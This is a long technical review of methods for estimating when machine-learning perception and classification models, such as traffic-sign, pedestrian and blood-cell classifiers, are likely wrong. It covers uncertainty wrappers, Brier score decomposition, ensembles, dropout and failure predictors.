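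Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outcomes it stops, and warn that excellent detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, adopts this view because models sometimes succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The combined formula partly addresses this objection, because u covers the errors on familiar inputs, but it wrongly counts every success on an unfamiliar input as an error.

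### When the error rate inside a region changes

In the hypothetical wet November, only the mix of conditions changed, so the three regional estimates stayed correct. If the error rate within a region changes, the estimate for that region will be wrong, and the sensor readings may not show the change.

This can happen because an unmeasured factor becomes more common, like the stickers in the earlier example, or because the right answer changes, such as when a government gives an old symbol a new meaning. Kläs and colleagues separately assume that the test inputs represent the inputs in the scope and that the relation between inputs and correct answers is the same in the test data as on the road. Kläs calls a change in that relation concept drift and considers it unavoidable in the long run for most models.

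Suppose 2% of German signs get a new design that the classifier always misreads. In clear weather its error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.98 × 0.5% + 2%, or about 2.5%. The wrapper still gives 0.70%, because the rain, the light and the car's location haven't changed. Measuring batches would hardly help, since a batch of 50 would contain one new sign on average.

The combined formula can cover this change if the developers anticipate it. Kläs and colleagues let s grow with the time since the tests. If the developers had set s to 2% by then, the bound would be about 2.7%, just above the true rate.

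Otherwise, the developers need new labelled images. At the old error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 recent clear images should contain about one error, with only a 0.4% chance of five or more. At the new rate, it should contain about five. The developers can then retrain the classifier on the new signs, but they must also recalibrate the wrapper, because the old error counts describe the old model.

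### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

An attacker can slightly alter a sign, or the image of it, in a way that people barely notice but that makes the classifier return the wrong label. The change does not affect rainfall, light, distance or the car's location, and it may leave the image as sharp as before. The tree puts the altered image in the clear region, and the wrapper attaches its lowest estimate, 0.70%.

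More quality factors would not solve this in general, because an attacker chooses which images to present. A regional error rate describes images drawn as they occur on the road. The classifier gets about one clear image in 200 wrong, and an attacker can look for those images or create new ones, and present only those. The error rate on the attacker's images can then be close to 100%, while the rate on ordinary clear images remains 0.5%.

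Developers could count altered images as out of scope and include them in s. But people may attack more often once they find that attacks work, so past records are a poor guide to how frequent attacks will be. An attacker who knows how a detector works may also find changes that it does not flag.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the network's internal state, because an image can look valid and produce a confident answer without activating the internal features on which the network's predictions normally depend. The monitor would discard the answer in such cases. It might catch some altered images that pass every check on rain, light and location, but an attacker could try to make the images activate those features too.

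## How accurate have the estimates been in experiments?

Judging estimates one case at a time can favour the worse method. Suppose the wrapper estimates a 47.5% risk of error for every rainy night image, and a rival method estimates 0%. If the invented sign classifier gets one of these images right, the rival's estimate looks better for that image. But it is much worse over all 200 rainy night images, because the classifier gets 95 of them wrong. Researchers therefore score estimates on large sets of labelled cases, and the published studies of the uncertainty wrapper use the Brier score.

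### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, coded as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Lower scores are better. On the image above, the wrapper scores 0.475², or about 0.23, and the rival scores 0. Over the 200 images, the wrapper averages 0.25 and the rival 0.475.

Suppose a region has an error rate of p and every case in it gets the estimate u. The average score in the region is then

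p(1 − u)² + (1 − p)u² = p(1 − p) + (u − p)²

The expected score is lowest when u equals p, so an estimator cannot improve it by overstating or understating the risk. Even a perfect estimate has an expected score of p(1 − p), because every case in the region gets the same estimate, although the model is right on some and wrong on others.

Averaging over the regions, with each one weighted by its share of the cases, gives a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

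Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance is e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate. An estimator that gives every case the overall rate gets this score. Resolution is the average squared difference between a region's error rate and the overall rate, so it is large when the regions separate risky cases from safe ones. Unreliability is the average squared difference between a region's estimate and its observed error rate, so it measures miscalibration.

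For the invented classifier, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If the wrapper uses the upper bounds calculated earlier and the test images show the same error rates as before, the other two terms are:

| Region | Share | Error rate | Estimate | Resolution | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5% | 0.70% | 0.0002 | 0.000004 |
| Rainy | 8% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
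| Rainy and dark | 2% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 0.0041 | 0.00014 |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |

The Brier score is therefore 0.0196 − 0.0046 + 0.0002 = 0.0152. About 90% of the resolution comes from the 2% of images taken on rainy nights. The unreliability comes from using upper bounds instead of observed rates. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) requires a useful forecast to have, at minimum, more resolution than unreliability. This wrapper easily meets that standard, with a resolution of 0.0046 and an unreliability of 0.0002.

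The Fraunhofer researchers also report unspecificity and overconfidence. Unspecificity is variance minus resolution, so lower is better, and here it is 0.0150. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate. It is zero in this example because all three bounds lie above the observed rates.

Dividing unspecificity by the overall error rate and subtracting the result from 1 gives a more intuitive figure, the average regional error rate among the wrong outcomes. For the invented classifier, misclassified images lie in regions with an average error rate of 25%, and correctly classified images lie in regions with an average error rate of 1.5%. The difference, about 23 percentage points, equals resolution as a share of variance.

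The raw Brier score is hard to interpret without these parts. On the invented images, an estimator that always states a risk of 0% scores 0.0200, barely worse than the 0.0196 scored by one that always states the correct average. The score also depends on the mix of conditions. In the wet November, estimates that exactly match each region's error rate would score 0.042 instead of 0.015, only because more images are risky. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same test cases.

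### From 16% to 43% in one millimetre

A decision tree's estimate can jump sharply at the boundary between two of its regions. In the slides for their talk, Gerber and colleagues show a tree whose estimated risk of missing a pedestrian rises from 16% to 43% when the distance increases from 11.450 to 11.451 metres.

Both estimates can be statistically valid, since each is an average for its region, but they are poor for pedestrians near the boundary. Suppose one region runs from 0 to 11.45 metres and the other from 11.45 to 25 metres, pedestrians are spread evenly over these distances, and the risk rises linearly with distance. The risk at the boundary would then be about 28%. The tree's estimate would be about 12 points too low just below the boundary and 15 points too high just above it, and a tiny error in measuring the distance would determine which estimate the car received.

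Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother methods against the single tree. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car drove itself through a town while they recorded images of pedestrians crossing ahead of it. For each pedestrian, they stored the distance, the pedestrian's type and how much of the person was hidden, along with the sun's position, cloud, rain, fog, wind and road wetness. The training data covered the weather settings evenly. For the calibration and evaluation data, they sampled from ten years of weather observations.

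The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used network, with weights others had trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers did not tune it, because they wanted to test the estimates and not the detector. They had 1,204,119 training cases, 402,040 calibration cases and 400,884 evaluation cases, and no simulated sequence supplied images to both the calibration and the evaluation data. The confidence level was 99.99%.

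One of the smoother methods was a random forest, which averages the estimates of many trees. Each tree is built from a random resample of the training data, with only some of the factors available at each split. The trees therefore put their boundaries in different places, so their average changes in smaller steps.

A fuzzy decision tree sends a case down several branches at once, with a weight for each. In an example from the slides, the split on distance has branches centred on 2.37, 15.14 and 24.42 metres. A pedestrian at 8.76 metres is halfway between the near and middle centres, so half the weight goes down each of those branches. One half reaches a region with an estimate of 0.38, and the other half divides equally between regions with estimates of 0.08 and 0.24:

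0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27

If the pedestrian takes a step, the weights change slightly and so does the estimate. A soft decision tree is similar, but it has two branches at each split and shifts the weight between them along an S-shaped curve. Of the remaining two methods, one averages many fuzzy trees and the other averages many soft trees.

Smoothness makes an estimate harder to explain. An engineer can explain a single tree's estimate by following one path through the tree, but in a soft tree with eight levels, up to 256 regions may contribute to the estimate. To limit this problem, Gerber and colleagues let each split of a soft tree use only one factor, whereas the inventors of soft trees had used all the factors at each split. This restriction may have made the soft trees less accurate.

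For each method, they tried several settings and reported the version with the best Brier score:

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.12176 | 0.12109 | 0.00066 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.11908 | 0.00646 | 0.11261 | 0.05918 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.13568 | 0.01252 | 0.12316 | 0.07617 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.13799 | 0.00407 | 0.13393 | 0.08611 |
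| Soft tree | 0.16239 | 0.00001 | 0.16238 | 0.10664 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.16279 | 0.00001 | 0.16277 | 0.10751 |

The variance depends only on the detector, so it is 0.20284 for every method, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. All six methods had Brier scores below this, so they beat an estimator that always outputs the average risk. The random forest had the best Brier score, about 2% lower than the single tree's.

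The single tree's unreliability was 0.00066, so its estimates typically differed from the observed error rates by about 2.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.00066). Nearly all of this difference came from estimates that were too high, as expected from upper bounds at 99.99% confidence. The forest's reported overconfidence is about 80,000 times the single tree's. Gerber and colleagues conclude that this makes forests less attractive in many cases despite their better overall score, and that the choice of method is a trade-off.

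### Groups with only one case

The soft trees' unspecificity of 0.00001 is suspiciously good. If correct, it means that among pedestrians with the same estimate, the detector found either nearly all or nearly none. Developers could then predict almost perfectly which pedestrians the detector would miss, using little more than distance, visibility and weather, by replacing each estimate with the error rate among the pedestrians who share it. The single tree had the same factors and 1.2 million training cases, but its unspecificity was 0.121.

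A more likely explanation is how the cases were grouped. The formula requires groups of cases with the same estimate. A single tree has a limited number of regions, so many cases share each estimate, but a soft tree can give every pedestrian a slightly different one. If each distinct estimate forms its own group, most groups contain only one case. The error rate in such a group is either 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero.

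The invented rainy night images show the effect. When all 200 have the same estimate of 47.5%, they form one group with an unspecificity of 0.249 and an unreliability of zero. Adding a different, negligibly small number to each estimate puts each image in its own group, which lowers the unspecificity to zero and raises the unreliability to 0.249. The Brier score does not change, and the estimates are as good as before.

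Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove in general that when all estimates are distinct, the ungrouped calculation makes unreliability equal to the Brier score and resolution equal to the variance. The soft trees fit this pattern almost exactly, with an unreliability of 0.16238 and a Brier score of 0.16239. The averages in a random forest would sometimes coincide, which is consistent with its small but visible unspecificity.

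The claim that this happened in the pedestrian study is an inference, because Gerber and colleagues define the terms but do not describe how they grouped the cases. They attribute the low unspecificity to the smoother methods' higher resolution. Prati and Johari do not discuss the study.

If the inference is right, the overconfidence figures are also unreliable. In a group of one, every missed pedestrian counts as evidence of overconfidence unless the estimate was 100%. An estimator that gave everyone a risk of about 28.3%, the correct average, with tiny differences between pedestrians, would have an overconfidence of 0.283 × 0.717², or about 0.145, which is higher than any figure in the table. Groups of one also produce more apparent overconfidence than underconfidence whenever most of the risks are below 50%, which is the bias Gerber and colleagues observed in the smoother methods.

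The forest may still be overconfident, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much. The Brier scores do not depend on the grouping, so the forest's small advantage over the single tree and the soft trees' poor result remain valid.

### Comparing smooth and stepped estimates fairly

A fair comparison would group similar estimates, for example all those between 20% and 30%, but the result depends on how the groups are chosen. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, points out that using more groups improves resolution. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots the same rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 groups to show how much their apparent calibration changes with the number of groups.

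That paper's remedy is isotonic regression, which sorts the cases by estimate and merges neighbouring groups until the observed error rate never falls as the estimate rises. The data therefore determine the groups. Prati and Johari show that this version of the decomposition remains informative even when every estimate is different. The method assumes that a higher estimate should mean a higher risk, so it can understate the miscalibration of an estimator that ranks cases wrongly.

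Smooth estimates can also be well calibrated. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) compared ways of correcting the probabilities from seven image classifiers. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, sorting the probabilities into fixed groups reduced miscalibration by over 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. With isotonic regression, accuracy fell only to 77.0%. Joining the steps of the isotonic regression with straight lines and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gave the best Brier score of all the methods.

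Developers could try something similar with the pedestrian forest by keeping its ranking of the cases, dividing the ranking into groups and calculating an upper bound for each group from fresh calibration data. This would restore the statistical basis of the bounds, but the estimates would again move in steps. It would also be harder to explain why a pedestrian belongs to a particular group.

### Blood cells from 100 donors

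Jöckel and colleagues tested the wrapper on real medical measurements instead of simulated ones. The data came from flow cytometry, in which blood cells pass one at a time through laser beams and an instrument records the light from markers attached to them. They had samples from 100 healthy donors, each containing about 65,000 cells and other particles, and used 33 for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

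Four small neural networks each predicted whether a cell was of a particular type. One detected lymphocytes, a family of white blood cells, and the others detected three kinds of lymphocyte, namely B cells, T cells and natural killer cells. Specialists provided the correct answers, identifying cell types by drawing boundaries on plots of marker intensity.

The basic wrapper used the marker intensities as quality factors, on the assumption that very high or very low values are easier to classify than intermediate ones. The researchers then tried adding three kinds of factor that compare a cell with the rest of its blood sample:

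- Density measures how many other cells in the sample have similar marker values.
- Homogeneity is the share of cells in the same cluster to which the network gave the same answer.
- Percentile is the cell's rank within the sample on each marker.

They also varied how the wrapper used the network's own answer. The baseline ignored it, while the other versions either treated it as a factor or had separate trees for "yes" and "no". The main Brier scores, using the better of those two designs for each set of factors, were:

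| Cell type | Variance | Baseline | Markers and answer | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.00468 | 0.00311 | 0.00279 | 0.00255 (with density) |
| B cells | 0.00182 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 (markers and answer) |
| T cells | 0.00097 | 0.00048 | 0.00039 | 0.00039 (markers and answer) |
| Natural killer cells | 0.00656 | 0.00511 | 0.00486 | 0.00429 (with density and homogeneity) |

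Using the network's answer helped for every cell type. The extra factors helped only for lymphocytes and natural killer cells, where the networks made more errors. Adding percentiles made the estimates for natural killer cells worse than the baseline, with a score of about 0.0059, mainly because it doubled the unreliability. Developers therefore have to test each factor, since even a plausible one can make the estimates worse.

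The differences between versions are small, and the researchers compared the versions on the same 34 donors whose scores they report, so some of the best versions' advantage may be luck. The published figures for T cells also contain a mistake. The better version's unspecificity and unreliability should add up to its Brier score, but they add up to 0.00031 and the stated score is 0.00039.

For B cells, the unspecificity of about 0.0001, against an error rate of 0.18%, implies that the average misclassified cell lay in a region where the network was wrong about 95% of the time. The wrapper seems to have found a systematic fault in the network more than cells that were hard to measure. For a yes-or-no question, developers could remove most of those errors by reversing the network's answer in such regions, but Jöckel and colleagues do not report trying this.

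### From single cells to a whole blood sample

Doctors are usually more interested in the share of each cell type than in any one cell. Jöckel and colleagues therefore added up the estimates for individual cells. If u is the estimate for a cell, the bounds on the number of lymphocytes in a sample are

lowest number = sum of (1 − u) over all cells the network calls lymphocytes

highest number = cells called lymphocytes + sum of u over all the others

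Suppose the network calls 20,000 of 65,000 particles lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1%, and rejects the other 45,000, each with an uncertainty of 0.5%. The number of lymphocytes is then between 19,800 and 20,225, or 30.5% to 31.1% of the sample.

The share of each of the three kinds of lymphocyte is relative to the total number of lymphocytes, which is also uncertain. The printed formula divides both bounds by the lowest total. This makes the upper bound cautious, but a strict lower bound would divide by the highest total. In the example, with at least 2,000 B cells, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 10.1%, while dividing by the highest total gives 9.9%.

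In most test samples, the range contained the true share. It also tended to be wider in samples where the network's answer was further off, so a wide range was a useful signal to look more closely. The researchers did this for natural killer cells in three samples and found a different problem in each:

- In sample 26, the network disagreed with the specialists' boundaries, and the researchers concluded that the network was right.
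- In sample 28, the chosen markers did not separate two groups of cells, so a new blood sample or other markers would be necessary.
- In sample 18, the network was wrong. The wrapper marked the right cluster of cells as uncertain, but its range was too narrow to include the true share.

All the scores in this study count a disagreement with a specialist as an error, and sample 26 shows the limit of this measure. With error rates between 0.1% and 0.7%, even a few misplaced boundaries could account for much of the total. Sample 18 shows that a bound on a region's average error rate need not hold for an unusual donor, because the network may be much less accurate on that donor's cells than on the calibration donors' cells in the same region.

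### How much the wrappers explained

The raw Brier scores in these studies range from 0.0001 to 0.12, mostly because the models' error rates differ. Dividing each score by the variance removes much of this effect. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the variance that the estimates explained, minus a penalty for miscalibration. This share is zero for an estimator that always gives the average risk and 100% for one that perfectly predicts which outputs are wrong.

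The table also includes the traffic-sign classifier of Groß and colleagues, with a wrapper that makes a separate estimate for each picture. For blood cells, the table uses the best versions. The last two columns are calculated from unspecificity, as explained above.

| Task | Overall error rate | Variance explained | Average regional error rate, wrong outcomes | Average regional error rate, right outcomes |
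|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 28% | 40% | 57% | 17% |
| Traffic signs | 7.9% | 9% | 17% | 7% |
| Lymphocytes | 0.47% | 46% | 48% | 0.2% |
| B cells | 0.18% | 94% | 95% | 0.01% |
| T cells | 0.10% | 60% | 69% | 0.03% |
| Natural killer cells | 0.66% | 35% | 43% | 0.4% |

The estimates were informative in every study, but to very different degrees. For traffic signs, misclassified pictures came from regions where the classifier was right 83% of the time on average. Most of these errors happened under conditions that the wrapper rated as fairly safe. A version of the wrapper that also uses earlier pictures of the same sign explained 32%.

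The figure may be low because Groß and colleagues had trained their classifier on images with artificial rain, darkness and dirt. A model trained this way makes fewer weather-related errors for a weather-based wrapper to predict. YOLOv3 had no special training for the simulated weather, and the pedestrian wrapper also had data on how far away and how well hidden each person was.

The share of variance explained also depends on the test conditions. For the invented classifier, exact regional error rates explain 23% of the variance on the original images and 31% in the wet November. The table therefore allows a rough comparison, but not a ranking of how well the researchers built their wrappers.

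### Simulated pedestrians and real roads

The 40% for pedestrians is probably higher than a real car could achieve with the same wrapper. The simulator supplied the exact distance and visibility of every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. A real car would lack the distance to a missed pedestrian unless another sensor, such as radar or lidar, had detected them.

The calibration and evaluation images also came from the same simulator. The single tree's low overconfidence shows that the bounds held for new drives through simulated weather, but it is no evidence that they would hold for real rain, a scratched camera lens or real pedestrians' clothing. The traffic-sign study has a weaker form of the same problem, because its photographs are real but its defects are artificial. The blood-cell study avoids this problem, but all its donors were healthy, so the estimates remain untested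 on patients with blood diseases.

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, who developed the wrapper, led all three studies and chose the tasks, factors and competing methods. People who know a method well tend to get better results with it than others would. This does not make the results wrong, and the researchers published unfavourable ones, such as the forest's better Brier score and the failure on sample 18. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes how the institute and the engineering company IAV applied the wrapper to an existing component, but this was not an outside test either.

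The closest outside evidence is less encouraging. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) tested several monitors on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images. One monitor, a decision tree, used the weather, road type, time of day and measures of brightness, contrast and blur to predict when a newer YOLO detector would miss an object. The researchers trained it on 6,127 images and drew the test images from another 2,626.

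The tree correctly raised an alarm on 19% of the test images, missed an error on 22% and raised a false alarm on 21%. For a monitor that raised alarms at random, the figures were 20%, 19% and 24%. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the tree was about as good as the random monitor at improving safety. The numbers are too imprecise to show a small difference. Errors with and without an alarm should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 40% to 47%.

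This experiment did not test the uncertainty wrapper, because the tree gave a yes-or-no alarm instead of a probability and used no separate calibration data or upper bounds. A tree can rank risks usefully but still give poor alarms if no region is dangerous enough to stand out. The researchers had also removed the 13% of images that fell outside the conditions they considered suitable for the detector, which probably left less variation for any monitor to find.

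The choice of factors may matter more than any of this. Salvi and colleagues used factors that describe the whole scene, while Gerber and colleagues also used factors that describe the individual pedestrian. A city street on a clear day can contain a nearby car in full view and a distant one half hidden behind a van. Weather and brightness are the same for both, so a tree that uses only those factors must assign them the same risk.

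## Why not take the uncertainty from the model itself?

A detector processes the pixels that show whether a pedestrian is close and in full view or half hidden behind a van, so its output may indicate a risk that weather and brightness do not. Engineers can get an uncertainty estimate from a model in several ways, which differ in the errors they detect and the computing time they need.

### Scores from the last layer

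A classifier's last layer calculates one number for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers, z₁ to z_K, into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / [e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)]

Suppose a classifier for only three signs calculates 5 for "30", 3 for "80" and 0 for "stop". The scores are then 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. The classifier answers "30", and 1 minus the highest score gives an uncertainty of 12.4%. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the highest score as a widely used measure of confidence. Finding it takes practically no extra time, because the classifier calculates the scores anyway.

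The model's scores can show a close call between answers it was trained to give, such as when a blurred sign could be a 30 or an 80. They are much less useful for unfamiliar inputs, because they have to add up to 1 across those answers. *Responsible Model Deployment via Model-Agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2023) shows a shirt to which a clothing classifier gave the wrong label with a score of 0.94, even though the training data contained hardly any shirts like it.

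### Rescaling the scores

If a model's scores are too high or too low on average, engineers can correct them with temperature scaling. They divide the last layer's outputs by one constant T before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits a set of held-out labelled cases. In the example, T = 2 changes the scores to 69%, 25% and 6%. The answer is still "30", but the uncertainty rises from 12% to 31%.

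Researchers often measure the result by the expected calibration error, which is found by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classify brain scans were slightly underconfident. Temperature scaling with an average T of 0.62 cut this calibration error from 6.6 percentage points to 2.0 for one network and from 7.2 to 1.6 for the other.

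Using one temperature for all images can still leave large errors in the uncertainty estimates for each condition. Suppose the invented sign classifier's rescaled scores give an average uncertainty of 1.2% on clear images, 6% on rainy daylight images and 22% on rainy night images. The overall average of 2.0% equals the overall error rate, but the estimate for rainy nights is less than half the true error rate of 47.5%. In the wet November, the average estimate would rise to 4.2%, while the actual error rate would rise to 6.6%.

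Rescaling also does little to separate risky inputs from safe ones. With two possible answers, it leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, and two images that produce the same numbers in the last layer get the same estimate at every temperature. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which tests models on degraded images, reports a negative result for temperature scaling and explains that the method redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that is missing from the scores.

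### Several networks

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks of the same design from different random starting points and average their scores. If three networks give the label "30" scores of 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the uncertainty is 25%. A car with only the first network would have used an uncertainty of 5%.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) explains why the disagreement is informative. Networks trained from different starting points reach different solutions, so they tend to disagree where the training data do not determine the answer. An ensemble can therefore detect some gaps in the training data as well as borderline inputs. It cannot detect a mistake that all its members make, such as giving a redesigned sign its old meaning. The house-number test by Aldomà and colleagues also showed that unfamiliar inputs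 do not always cause disagreement.

An ensemble requires training each network separately and running all of them on every image. If each network takes 20 milliseconds per image, running five in succession takes 100 milliseconds, but a camera that captures 30 images a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) avoids this delay for traffic signs by giving each successive image of a sign to a different network and combining the answers. It reports the benefits of an ensemble with only one network running at a time, although the estimate for the first image still comes from a single network.

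BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that it performed worse than a deep ensemble and behaved much like a single ordinary network.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network of this kind has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction for an input x, given the training data D, averages over all the weights:

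p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with samples. The best-known method is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. With this method, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and average the scores. This needs only one trained network but many runs per image.

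In principle, a Bayesian network captures the same kinds of error as an ensemble, but in practice the results depend on how it is approximated. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), which deals with autonomous vehicles, concludes from earlier experiments that deep ensembles tend to beat Monte Carlo dropout on both accuracy and uncertainty. The brain-scan study averaged 20 dropout runs per image and got calibration errors of 7.0 and 7.4 points, slightly worse than the 6.6 and 7.2 from a single run without dropout. That study concludes that either dropout averaging or temperature scaling restores calibration, but its figures support this only for temperature scaling.

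| Estimate | Errors it can register | Errors it tends to miss | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer scores | Close calls between known answers | Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs | Practically none |
| Rescaled scores | The same, with the average level corrected | The same, and changes in conditions | Practically none |
| Deep ensemble | Close calls and some gaps in the training data | Mistakes shared by all the networks | One run per network |
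| Monte Carlo dropout | Roughly the same as an ensemble | Mistakes that persist in every run | One run per sample, often 20 or more |

### How the model's own estimates hold up on degraded inputs

An influential 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues found that rescaling is not enough when the inputs change and that ensembles stay better calibrated, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). Newer results mostly support the finding about ensembles but show that how the individual networks are trained matters a great deal.

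*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested networks on images with 15 artificial defects, including noise, blur and bad weather, at five levels of severity. The calibration error of a network pretrained on other images rose from 4% to 10% as the defects got worse, while the error of a deep ensemble of such networks stayed at about 1% to 2%. But the error of deep ensembles exceeded 16% when the networks were trained from scratch on a smaller collection of images. These figures are averages over the 15 defects, so the error for the worst defect was probably higher.

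*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on real changes in the data. The researchers trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on images from new sources, such as a different medical scanner, laboratory or region. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks on both familiar and changed images. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were clearly better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results. Rescaling each network's outputs before averaging them worked better on changed images, though rescaling the average often worked better on familiar ones.

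Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective remedy for single networks was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out data used for rescaling. They added about 10% as many textures as there were held-out images. Calibration on changed images improved across all the tasks, but calibration on familiar images got worse on several of them. This is likely because the textures lead to a higher temperature, which makes the model less confident about everything. Lower confidence helps when the model is overconfident on rainy images, but it hurts on clear images if the model's confidence was already right. For ensembles, adding the textures often did harm.

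netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection*, from a project funded by an Austrian grant programme, reports a smaller test on a recent YOLO detector under changed conditions. An ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both gave worse uncertainty estimates than the detector's ordinary confidence score, and they ran at lower frame rates. The project had not tuned the methods much, so this is weak evidence against ensembles in general, but it is a good reason to test the ordinary confidence score first.

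Models' own estimates can thus stay well calibrated on degraded images, especially in ensembles of pretrained networks. But an average calibration error of 1 to 2 percentage points is large for a car that is allowed to act only when the risk is below 1%. The error may come mainly from images with much higher risks, but an average over all images can't show whether it does.

### The case for an outside estimate

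A separate estimator can use information the model does not have, such as the GPS signal and the rain sensor's reading in the example by Kläs and Jöckel. Engineers could connect the rain sensor to the network instead, but they would need training images with matching sensor readings and would have to retrain the network.

The wrapper's error rates also come from data the model never trained on. This is a clear advantage over raw scores, which can be far too confident if the network has memorised its training images. The advantage over rescaled scores is weaker, because engineers fit the temperature on held-out data too. Engineers can also group images by score and calculate an upper bound for each group, as Park and colleagues did, so the wrapper's statistical method does not depend on using rain or light as factors.

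A model's own uncertainty score is harder to inspect than a decision tree. If a tree assigned a lower risk to heavy rain than to drizzle, an engineer would notice and look for a mistake in the data, but nobody can check the millions of weights behind a softmax score in this way.

Finally, the wrapper leaves the model unchanged and needs only its predictions. A car maker that buys a sign classifier may get labels without scores, and may have no right or means to train five versions of it. The car maker can still build a wrapper if it has labelled images.

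### The case for the model's own estimate

The wrapper's main weakness is that it gives every image in a region the same estimate. If nobody listed stickers as a quality factor, a sign with a sticker gets the same low bound as any other sign in clear weather. But if the sticker makes a 30 look partly like an 80, the classifier's scores for that image may shift towards 50–50.

In the traffic-sign results of Cireşan and colleagues, the least confident 1% of images contained more than half of the errors. In the study by Groß and colleagues, most errors happened under conditions that the wrapper rated as fairly safe. The two studies used different test images, so they do not show that confidence scores predict errors better than weather factors on the same task.

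The list can also omit an obvious factor. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) studied a model that predicts failures and found that it lacked fog density as an input, an omission that had gone unnoticed. If experts can overlook fog, they are likely to overlook rarer conditions too.

Comparing the two kinds of estimate directly requires testing them on the same cases. Jöckel and Kläs compared uncertainty wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021. In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues compared the wrapper with a model's own estimates and with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers. It was built for reliability, but an estimator that gave the average risk for every input would also be reliable.

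### Risk Advisor

A separate estimator does not have to use a short list of factors. Lahoti and colleagues built Risk Advisor, which learns to predict a classifier's failures from the same inputs the classifier gets:

1. Run the finished classifier on its training data and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train ten failure predictors on the inputs and these marks. Each predictor consists of many small decision trees and uses different random samples of the data.
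3. For a new input, average the ten predicted probabilities of error.
4. Split the uncertainty about whether an error will occur into the average entropy of the ten predictions and the disagreement between them.

Risk Advisor attributes a high probability of error to the model's limits, high average entropy to variability in the data, and disagreement to data shift, meaning that the input is unlike the training data. Engineers might respond to the model's limits by using a more flexible model, to variability by passing the case to a person, and to data shift by collecting more data.

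Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on six families of classifier, using images and tables of data. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With few exceptions, Risk Advisor scored higher than the classifiers' own confidence. In separate tests of data shift, such as applying a model trained on white wine to red wine, some classifiers tended to be more confident about unfamiliar cases than familiar ones. The disagreement between the failure predictors distinguished the two much better.

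It also helped in choosing new training data. For a heart-disease classifier applied in other countries, adding the 20% of extra cases with the highest disagreement raised accuracy on the new patients from about 60% to 90%. When cases were chosen in other ways, accuracy stayed at about 70% even with twice as many.

Risk Advisor's attribution of errors to causes has weaker support. Lahoti and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, because the true cause of an error is rarely known in real data. They built one dataset for each cause and compared maps of the estimates with where the errors occurred. The attribution can also be misleading. If two answers are equally likely to be correct in some area, any classifier is wrong half the time there, so Risk Advisor gives a 50% probability of error and attributes it to the model's limits, although no better model could help.

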